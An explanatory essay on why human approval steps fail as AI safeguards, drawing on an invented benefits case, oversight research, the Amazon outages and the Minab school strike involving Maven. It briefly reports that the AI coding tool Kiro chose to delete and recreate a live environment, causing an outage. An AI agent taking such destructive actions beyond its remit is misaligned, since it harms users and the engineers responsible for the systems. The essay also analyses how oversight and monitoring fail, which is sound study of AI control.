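# Human approval steps in AI oversight: why they fail under incident review and how to design better ones

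## What an approval step is and what an incident review does

An approval step is the point where an AI system's output or action waits for a person, the approver, to accept or refuse it. Many organisations use approval steps to control the risk of an AI system. For example, a doctor signs a report that software drafted, or a programmer allows a coding agent to delete a folder.

After a harm or a near miss, a company, safety board, regulator, court or public inquiry usually examines what happened. Here, "incident review" means any such examination, and "investigators" means the people who conduct it. If the error had to pass an approval step, investigators often find that a person approved it, and they may also find that this person had no realistic chance of noticing anything wrong.

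In safety engineering, an approval step is a barrier, meaning anything that can stop an error before it causes harm, such as a person, a technical limit or a procedure. Industries where major accidents are possible use several layers of barriers, and *Human Factors in Barrier Thinking* (2015), a talk at a process-safety conference, describes human performance as the barrier they rely on most widely. A working group of Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors wrote in a 2016 white paper, excerpted on the safety website SAFTENG, that an organisation should know which controls it depends on and how reliable it can expect each to be.

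An approval step can also be a compliance checkbox, which people judge by whether it took place rather than whether it prevents harm. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of what an auditor might tick off, such as whether a stop button exists or whether staff have heard about their tendency to trust machines too much. An auditor could tick every item without learning whether anyone has ever caught an error.

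### One approval from start to finish

In an invented case, a housing benefit agency uses an AI system to read claims and recommend decisions. The income limit is 1,800 euros a month. One claimant earns 1,150 euros every four weeks at a warehouse, and in May has two paydays, on the 1st and the 29th. The system adds the two payments, records a monthly income of 2,300 euros and recommends refusal. But the claimant receives thirteen payments a year, which average about 1,246 euros a month, so the claim should succeed.

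The recommendation goes to a caseworker. Her screen shows the claim number, the recommended refusal, the reason ("income above limit"), the figure of 2,300 euros and a confidence score of 96%. The payslips are in a separate archive with its own login. The screen has two buttons, Approve and Return. She clicks Approve forty seconds after opening the case.

That click changes the status of the claim to "refused", puts a letter in the evening print run and stops a provisional payment to the landlord. The software logs the claim number, her staff number, when she opened the claim and when she clicked, the decision and the version of the AI system. It does not record what she looked at or considered. Two months later, before anyone has heard the appeal, the claimant loses the flat.

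The same sequence occurs in AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) breaks a review into four operations: the software pauses the action, shows the person some context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Unlike the caseworker, whose job is approving, the person who approves an agent's actions is often the one who set its task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between user and overseer.

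### Approving, monitoring and checking afterwards

The agency could have involved a person differently. It could have sent refusals by default while a supervisor watched a dashboard and held back any that looked odd, or sent every letter automatically and had a team read a sample of the month's refusals later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual labels: a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

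An approval step and a veto differ in what happens when the human does nothing. The labels hide this difference because they sound like degrees of closeness to the machine. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes an approval requirement as a gate and a power of veto as a switch. The two are adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. If the caseworker goes to lunch, the claim waits under an approval step, but under a veto the refusal goes out when the time to object ends.

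Checking a decision afterwards cannot help the person it affected unless somebody reverses it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports on tutors who read the logs of students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. The students already had those answers, so the feedback could only improve later ones. According to Baum and Laux, the amount of time that passes does not determine whether a check counts as control before the fact. If the agency held a day's refusals overnight until someone had read them, that would still be control before the fact.

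An approval step therefore guarantees that no output takes effect until a person acts, but it guarantees nothing about the judgement behind the act. Baum and Laux would not call someone an overseer if she must click "approve" on every decision but does so without real judgement. They also see a tension between the two roles, because an approver is a working part of the process, which stops unless she acts, while an overseer needs some distance from it. Other researchers use "oversight" more loosely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Baum and Laux, allows one person to hold both roles, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also corrects it. The paper treats oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

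### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four necessary conditions for a person in that position to be able to reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the overseer can really change what happens. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. The Return button could easily be one. If it feeds the same payslips to the same software, the same refusal will be back in the morning. Managers can produce this effect too. From 2014 to 2019 Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support, and advisers had formal authority to override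 it. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, watches over the EU institutions' handling of personal data.)

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. The caseworker doesn't need to understand how the model works, but she does need to know that the employer pays every four weeks. Only the payslips in the other archive show that, and on her screen the 2,300 euros looks like any other monthly income.

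Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. This depends on the job as well as on a person's temperament and sobriety. People lack self-control in this sense if their job is so dull that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. By the 180th claim of the day, nearly all of them correct, the caseworker may be in that state through no fault of her own. Automation bias, the pull towards accepting a machine's answer, makes it worse. In a small trial reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI system had graded, which is under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

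The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. An agency undermines this if it ranks staff by claims closed per hour or requires a written report for every Return but nothing for an Approve. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding when they doubt they can justify it. Under Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare payments between 2016 and 2019, many employees processed debt notices without proper review while their targets rewarded volume. In the EDPS account, these employees had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system, so the lack of fitting intentions was enough to make their oversight fail.

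Suppose the caseworker lacks all four. Clicking Return resubmits the claim unchanged, she can't see the payslips, it is late in a monotonous shift, and her appraisal depends on speed. The approval step still exists, because the software sends no letter until she clicks, and it logs the click. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call such an arrangement "fictional human oversight" and argue that the record of a human review may then be poor evidence that the organisation could have detected or stopped anything.

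Sterz and colleagues derive the four conditions from conceptual argument, not from an experiment. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of each condition is enough in a given setting. The EDPS adopts the list with one small change, replacing self-control with "agency", which it explains as being able to override the system when appropriate. This shifts the emphasis from the approver's state of mind to her authority, and an organisation that checks only for authority could overlook the exhausted caseworker.

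Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible. On this account, a caseworker who lacked any of them was not morally responsible for catching the error, whatever the log contains. Her managers were morally responsible if they had the power, knowledge and self-control to deal with the same risk. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility follows its own rules, which differ between areas of law and between countries.

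### Kinds of incident review

Suppose the eviction reaches the newspapers. Several kinds of review could follow, and each has a different purpose.

The agency itself might hold a postmortem, an internal review meant for learning. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that EU institutions respond to a failure with root-cause analysis (a step-by-step search for underlying causes) and "not scapegoating", and that they put the lessons into staff training. A postmortem can be quick and draw on people who know the system, but the organisation is examining itself.

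A safety board investigates the causes of an incident from outside the organization involved. The model comes from transport, and benefit agencies seldom have such a board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes how staff gather facts at the scene and from records and interviews, reconstruct the sequence of events, determine a probable cause and publish a report, usually aiming to finish within 12 to 24 months. They do not investigate crimes. The NTSB regards its safety recommendations as the most important product of an investigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, takes a similar view. Its *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) states that a final report has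 to establish what happened, how and why, because preventing the next accident depends on it.

Courts decide liability. The evicted claimant might sue for compensation or ask a judge to annul the refusal, and the court must then apply a legal standard to the parties in the case, whether or not its judgment makes future claimants safer. In Europe that standard can include the AI Act's duty of effective human oversight for high-risk systems. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide case by case what "effective" means.

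A public inquiry serves accountability, which Sterz and colleagues describe, using an established definition, as "an obligation to explain and to justify [one's] conduct". It can call ministers and senior managers as well as the caseworker, and ask why the agency bought the system and who decided that one click was enough protection. Australia held a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, into Robodebt.

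### Probable cause and contributing factor

Two terms from accident investigation, "probable cause" and "contributing factor", recur in arguments about approvers. Probable cause is a safety board's official finding of what brought an accident about. ICAO's international rules, quoted in *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) by the pilots' federation IFALPA, define causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and contributing factors as those whose absence would have reduced its probability or severity. Under these rules, neither finding implies fault or liability.

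A 2008 ICAO paper contains an older and stricter test, under which a cause is anything whose removal would have prevented the event or lessened the injuries. Because no output passes an approval step until a person clicks to approve it, any harmful output would have done no harm without that click. An investigator who looks for a necessary human act will therefore always find one, recorded with a staff number and a time. But under the same test, the faulty treatment of four-weekly pay and the decision to keep payslips off the screen are also causes, and the test provides no way to rank them.

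How far back an incident review traces causes is a matter of judgement, and the NTSB has stopped at different points. In one case, a tug driver pushed an airliner into a parked aircraft while a colleague on foot was signalling to stop. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lack of communication between the two and the driver's failure to watch the colleague. It listed lightning, which had kept the ground crew off their headsets, as a contributing factor. After a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, investigators established that four bolts were missing, but according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, the probable cause included Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight.

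Using the word "causes" in a report affects what readers take away. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, wants the word removed from final reports because the media often read only the paragraph under that heading, which suggests that a few easily avoided errors explain everything. Pilots have an interest in this change because those paragraphs tend to name them, but several national authorities, including Australia's and Brazil's, have also dropped the word or never used it.

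Any honest account of the eviction will include the caseworker's click, however it is classified. An incident review has to determine whether a competent person with the same screen and queue could have caught the error and, if not, what arrangement would have caught it.

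## How approval steps get added and counted as safeguards

Organisations usually add an approval step because somebody wants assurance. The demand may come from a new law or from an accident that managers have to answer for. In the invented housing case, suppose the minister wants to know by Friday what will prevent another wrongful eviction. The agency can send one email requiring a second signature on every refusal, whereas correcting the way the system handles four-weekly pay, or putting the payslips on the caseworker's screen, would take months of budget requests and testing. A second signature is also easy to explain to a journalist and doesn't require anyone to admit that the software was unfit for the job.

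The agency then starts counting approvals, which is easy because the software already logs every click. At the end of the quarter, it can report that two people checked all 10,000 recommended refusals. If 300 of those recommendations were wrong, the report would be the same whether the approvers caught 290 of them or none. The minister needs to know the catch rate, which is the share of the system's errors that approvers refuse or correct. To calculate it, the agency would have to pay someone to rework a sample of claims from the payslips and find out which recommendations were wrong. The count of approvals is free, so the agency puts that in its annual report, and after a few years managers treat it as a measure of safety.

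### What 41 policies ask of the human

Legislators often follow the same reasoning. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten were manuals, policies and court cases about controversial risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green searched for recent legislation, academic and news coverage, and vendors' documentation to find them, then read each one to identify its central principle. The sample was not random, so the proportions describe only Green's collection.

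The documents take three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, mostly following Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Fourteen require that a human keep discretion over the decision. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's system has a high impact. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, because their drafters had noticed that an official can satisfy the weaker rules by rubber-stamping.

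Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is the easiest to get around, because any nominal human involvement satisfies its wording. It also changes little in courts and child-welfare offices, where a human usually made the final decision already. Policies that rely on discretion assume officials will override the algorithm when it is wrong, but in most of the experiments and field studies Green reviews, people were poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. One exception is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

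None of the seven stricter documents defines "meaningful". As a rough indicator, some guidance suggests that regulators should treat decisions as solely automated if officials agree with the algorithm too often. Counting overrides is better than counting clicks, but it does not show whether the overrides were right. A caseworker who returned one in thirty claims at random would look more independent than one who approved them all, but would catch hardly any more errors.

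The second objection is that requiring human oversight legitimises faulty systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing defendants. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing.

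The requirement also shifts blame to the people who use the system. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the system.

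Green has better evidence for the first objection than for the second. These cases show courts, vendors and officials using human oversight to defend a tool. They do not show that anyone would have given up the tool without that defence, and the claim about legitimacy partly depends on this.

Green's alternative, "institutional oversight", requires an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency first asks whether the use would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement could even make decisions worse. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. They should also do so by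 default in mixed cases, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

Green proposes that any agency planning to combine people and algorithms must test them together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners, and must keep monitoring them after launch. The public or an elected body would review the agency's written justification and could reject it. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. In 2022, Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before deployment.

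### When the procedure becomes the evidence

An agency could also learn to produce Green's written justification as routinely as it produces clicks. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar problem in American employment law. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but did not spell out how employers should comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These visible measures resembled legal institutions, but an employer could adopt all of them without changing whom it hired or promoted.

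More surprisingly, Edelman and her colleagues studied federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether the procedures worked. Employers had in effect helped to decide what the law meant. This is often called symbolic compliance, although Edelman did not think the procedures were always empty, and some did change how employers behaved. The same could happen with "meaningful human oversight". If the law leaves the phrase undefined, the organisations that use AI will supply the first working definition, and it will probably be something they already do.

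Michael Power, a professor of accounting, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why auditors tend to accept such definitions. An auditor can rarely repeat the work of a hospital or a bank, so audits examine the organisation's own system of control, and organisations build controls that produce records for the auditor. Approval steps suit this well because each one records a name, a time and a decision.

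Power described two ways this goes wrong. The paperwork can stop reflecting the work, so that the audit is clean whatever the staff do. Or staff can shift their effort to whatever the auditor checks, as caseworkers would if they spent so long writing reasons for each approval that they had no time to open the payslips. Power interpreted British institutions and measured little, and neither he nor Edelman was writing about approving AI outputs. Their work explains how people could come to treat a count as a measure of safety, but not how often this happens with AI.

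### Amazon, December 2025 to October 2026

Amazon added approval steps after a series of outages, though the company and the press disagree about much of what happened. In December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, use to track their spending went down for 13 hours. According to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Indian Express's *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*, engineers had been making changes with Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, which opted to "delete and recreate the environment". The Stack reports that a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times there had been two such outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable".

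Amazon replied in February that the cause was a misconfigured role, meaning that the engineer's account had wider permissions than intended. The new safeguards it listed included "mandatory peer review for production access", so part of its remedy for excess permissions was to require a person's approval for access to the live system. As The Stack pointed out, Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an AI agent.

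In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The Indian Express and NDTV give details from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Q, an AI coding assistant, was listed in the documents as one contributor. On 5 March Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in a much larger outage, after someone deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

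Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, devoted part of a weekly meeting on 10 March to the outages. The Financial Times reported that a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes and other factors, and that somebody had deleted a reference to generative AI from a document before the meeting. The best-known claim is that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off every AI-assisted change. It appears in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which took it from the Financial Times.

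Amazon disputes several of these points, in its February and March statements and in replies to journalists.

| What the press reported | Amazon's answer |
|---|---|
| An AI tool caused the December outage | A misconfigured role caused it, and the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action |
| A second AI-related outage affected AWS | "Entirely false" |
| AI-written code caused several of the March outages | One incident involved an AI tool: an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. None involved AI-written code |
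| Senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff | False: there are no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |
| Job cuts led to more disruptions | Amazon denies the link |

Amazon's spokesperson told Canadian Occupational Safety, for *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, that it was inaccurate to suggest that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. The documents that Business Insider obtained describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Under the reset, two people had to review an engineer's work before a change, and engineers had to use a documentation and approval tool and pass automated checks. These requirements depend on how critical the system is and apply whether or not an engineer used AI, so Amazon could truthfully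 deny a rule about AI tools while adding approvals for its most important systems. Whether Treadwell ever proposed the senior sign-off rule remains unsettled.

Neither version of the sign-off addresses the reported causes well. The 5 March change skipped an existing approval process, so a further approval would help only if the software refused to deploy anything without it. A second engineer would have caught the error from the outdated wiki only if they knew the page was out of date. Amazon concluded that its systems let one user's error spread further than it should have, which suggests adding a technical limit on how far a single change can reach.

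The added reviews also needed reviewers, and Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Engineers told the Financial Times that they were dealing with more urgent incidents as a result, according to Techzine. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes a longstanding employee describing the workload as "untenable". Employees also told the Financial Times about a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business*. If there is more code to review and fewer people to review it, each review gets less time unless managers drop other work, though this does not prove that the cuts caused any outage.

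In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told the technology site The Register that human approval is "not necessarily the gold standard" for AI agents. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes much of the interview. Brandwine said people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Amazon prefers instead to give agents narrow permissions, set automated limits, keep complete logs, and hold the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does.

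Brandwine drew on experience and an analogy, and gave no catch rates. Hembree observes that Amazon also sells AI agents, and that customers can run more of them if nobody has to approve each action. The company was not necessarily contradicting its March decisions. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* explains that Brandwine's complaint was about rapid approvals, perhaps several a minute. Two engineers who review one change to a payment system may have an hour for it, though how well they use that hour depends on how many other changes are waiting.

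*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces a memo that Amazon published to its software engineers on 27 October 2026 with a revised description of their role. In the memo, Amazon's engineering leaders mainly advise judging engineers by long-term outcomes and not by which tools they use. They acknowledge that some teams had instead counted things like code changes and reviews because outcomes arrive late and are hard to measure. They call these measures "deeply flawed" because they are "disconnected from what matters", and warn against turning them into targets, but also say that the measures have correlated well with results so far. The memo is about productivity and sets no new rule for approvals, but a safety team has the same reason to count reviews, because the outcome it cares about, an outage that did not happen, is even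 harder to observe.

### One checklist, two results

Surgery has better data on what happens when a safety step spreads by mandate. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and requires the team to pause three times: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm details such as the patient's identity, the surgical site and any allergies. Like an approval step, the checklist holds up work until people confirm something, and a hospital can easily record that it was done.

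In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on the introduction of a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. They compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Many health authorities then adopted the checklist, and Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before and after 101 Ontario hospitals introduced the checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. Hospitals reported using it almost every time. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the adjusted complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

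One explanation is that Ontario's teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued this in a commentary published alongside the Ontario study. The eight hospitals had local leaders, training and researchers watching, while many Ontario hospitals had a form and a reporting deadline. On this view, the checklist works if teams do the checks, but mandating it mostly produces paperwork.

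The first study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, so other improvements during the same months could account for some of the change, and staff may have been more careful because they knew researchers were observing them. Ontario's hospitals also started with a much lower death rate, which left less room for improvement. In the four high-income hospitals of the 2009 study, the fall in deaths was too small to rule out chance. The checklist may still have helped in Ontario, since the result's margin of error allowed for a reduction in the odds of death of up to about 20%, and three months may be too short for teams to change their habits.

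The two studies do not show how much each explanation contributes, because the Ontario researchers worked from hospital records and did not watch the operations. But Ontario's compliance figures would have been close to 100% under any of these explanations, so finding out whether patients were safer required comparing deaths and complications rather than relying on those figures.

### The case for adding a sign-off anyway

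An extra sign-off can be a sensible response to an incident even if the approvers catch very little. If engineers need approval from two colleagues to change a checkout system, they will make fewer changes each day, so there will be fewer recent changes to search through when something breaks. Having to document a change may also lead its author to notice a mistake before anyone else reads it. But neither benefit depends on the approvers' judgement. A fixed waiting period or a daily limit on changes would provide the first without taking up senior engineers' time.

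A sign-off can also show staff that managers are serious. At a company that has been pressing its developers to use AI every week, an engineer may reasonably assume that speed comes first. By calling the new measures "controlled friction", Treadwell signals to that engineer that a delay is now acceptable. The signal loses its force if managers leave delivery targets unchanged.

The best argument for a sign-off is that it can serve until a better safeguard is ready. Safety specialists generally rank added human checks among the weaker corrective actions, but an organisation can introduce one the same day, while a technical fix may take months. Treadwell made this argument himself in the document that NDTV quotes, where he called the new practices temporary and promised to invest "in parallel" in more durable safeguards, including rules that software would enforce.

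This defence depends on the organisation building the lasting fix and then reconsidering the sign-off. Amazon's reset had a 90-day limit, so the company at least had to decide whether to renew it. Most organisations set no such date, and removing a safeguard is harder than adding one, because the manager who removes it will have to explain that decision if anything goes wrong. In the housing agency, caseworkers could easily go on signing refusals twice long after the error in the treatment of four-weekly pay had been fixed.

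## What the approver can see and can refuse

A second signature on the housing refusals adds little if both caseworkers see the same screen and can only send the claim back to the same software. To stop an error, even a careful approver needs both epistemic access, meaning that something she sees looks different when the output is wrong, and causal power, meaning that her refusal changes what happens next.

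### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The fullest account comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials directly involved in the inquiry spoke to Bloomberg anonymously and said they could share only some of what they knew. They described a series of smaller failures, with no single catastrophic decision.

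The school building had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, the building became separate from the base between 2013 and 2016. It gained a fence, three public entrances and a painted sports field, and the watchtowers were removed. Commercial satellite images showed all this, and the school had its own website. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the armed forces with target information, still listed the building as part of the base.

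Officials told Bloomberg that at least one American analyst had noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database that informs targeting. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Kaine (2026), a US senator, asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target after they report one.

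The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said this order left less time to finalise targets. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, prepared with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff select targets and plan strikes. Listing proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. The school site was in Maven under its old classification and became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

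Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Journalists differ on how much Claude did. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes it as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) mentions only that it scans and summarises documents.

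Many people, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, normally handle a target before a launch. In this case, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings, confidence in the military classification stayed high from one stage to the next. The officials also told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though Bloomberg could not establish why. That belief is dangerous if false, because people who think the software has checked a record's age have a good reason not to check it themselves.

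A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract provides. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. According to a person familiar with the work, the function has already caught some anomalies.

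### Who approved the target and who verified it

The official position is that people made the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Centcom, said AI helps staff process large amounts of information quickly while humans keep final authority over what to attack and when. Retired general David Petraeus has also said he believes a person made the final call on Minab (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

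More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked the Pentagon in March whether a human had verified the accuracy of the target. Cooper did not answer their question in his statement. A commander can approve a target even if no one has recently checked what the building is used for. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

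Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the human analysts who compiled the target lists and missed the changes at the site. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) faults the way the military selects targets and argues that putting a human in the loop does not solve the problem.

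These accounts are mostly compatible with Bloomberg's. They agree that the wrong classification came from people and was years old. They leave open whether Maven made anyone less likely to notice the error, which is what the officials meant when they told Bloomberg that some staff relied on Maven too much. Albergotti wrote in March, before people involved in the inquiry described it to Bloomberg, so Bloomberg probably had better information. But its sources were also anonymous, and only the inquiry's evidence about what staff saw and believed could settle the question.

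That evidence may not appear soon. Cohen reported for CNN in July that Centcom had received the findings in April (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). An official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and required further examination. In October, sources told Bloomberg that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times).

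### Why a summary hides errors in its inputs

Suppose an approver sees only a system's summary of a case and knows nothing else about it. Whether she refuses can then depend only on the summary. If a false record and a true record produce the same summary, she is equally likely to refuse either:

P(refuse | summary, record false) = P(refuse | summary, record true)

The caseworker therefore catches errors of this kind at the same rate as she returns correct items that look the same. Suppose 200 housing claims with similar incomes are recommended for refusal for the same reason, and ten of those recommendations are wrong because of four-weekly pay. If she returns 20 on a hunch, she will catch one error on average and send back 19 correct refusals. To catch all ten, she would have to return all 200. Training her to concentrate harder wouldn't help, because nothing on the screen distinguishes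 the ten from the rest.

Real approvers usually know a little more than this. A caseworker who recognises the employer's name may remember that it pays every four weeks. An approver can also spot a summary that is absurd or contradicts itself. The equation applies fully only to errors that leave the summary looking normal. The error over the school at Minab was probably of this kind, because a building on a Guard Corps naval base is an ordinary entry on a list of military targets.

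Adding approvers does not solve this either. If five people check an item against separate sources, and each independently misses 20% of errors, all five will miss the same error only about three times in 10,000. But if all five start from the same false entry, the fifth is no more likely to recognise it than the first. At Centcom, a military lawyer's task is to confirm that a proposed target is lawful. A naval base is a lawful target, so a lawyer relying on the DIA's outdated data could have answered the legal question correctly and still approved an attack on a school. Just Security concludes that a legal review based on that data would not have exposed the error.

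A system like Maven can make this harder to notice. A commander who knows that it combines more than 150 inputs may reasonably assume that several of them support a building's classification. If they all take that classification from one database entry, they are only one piece of evidence. Just Security raises the possibility that such software did not create the error but gave it "a false aura of analytical confidence".

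The information an approver needs to catch an error depends on where the error is. In the housing case, the payslips were accurate and the AI system misinterpreted them, so the agency could fix the approval step by putting the payslips on the caseworker's screen. At Minab the record itself was false, so showing a commander the full DIA entry would only have repeated the mistake in more detail. To catch the error, someone had to compare the entry with an independent source, such as a recent satellite image, a map, the school's website or the analyst's 2019 note.

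The military had several ways of making that comparison. One is target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has established whether the vetting took place. Albergotti reports that staff would normally recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel if something seemed odd. But someone who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to find anything odd, so a check that depended on suspicion was unlikely to catch the error.

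Centcom's civilian-harm team, whose work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, could have given an independent view. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory. Officials told Bloomberg that cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one, that commanders had decided not to involve it in planning, and that no one on the team reviewed the site. Bloomberg says it is unclear whether the team would have raised doubts about the school.

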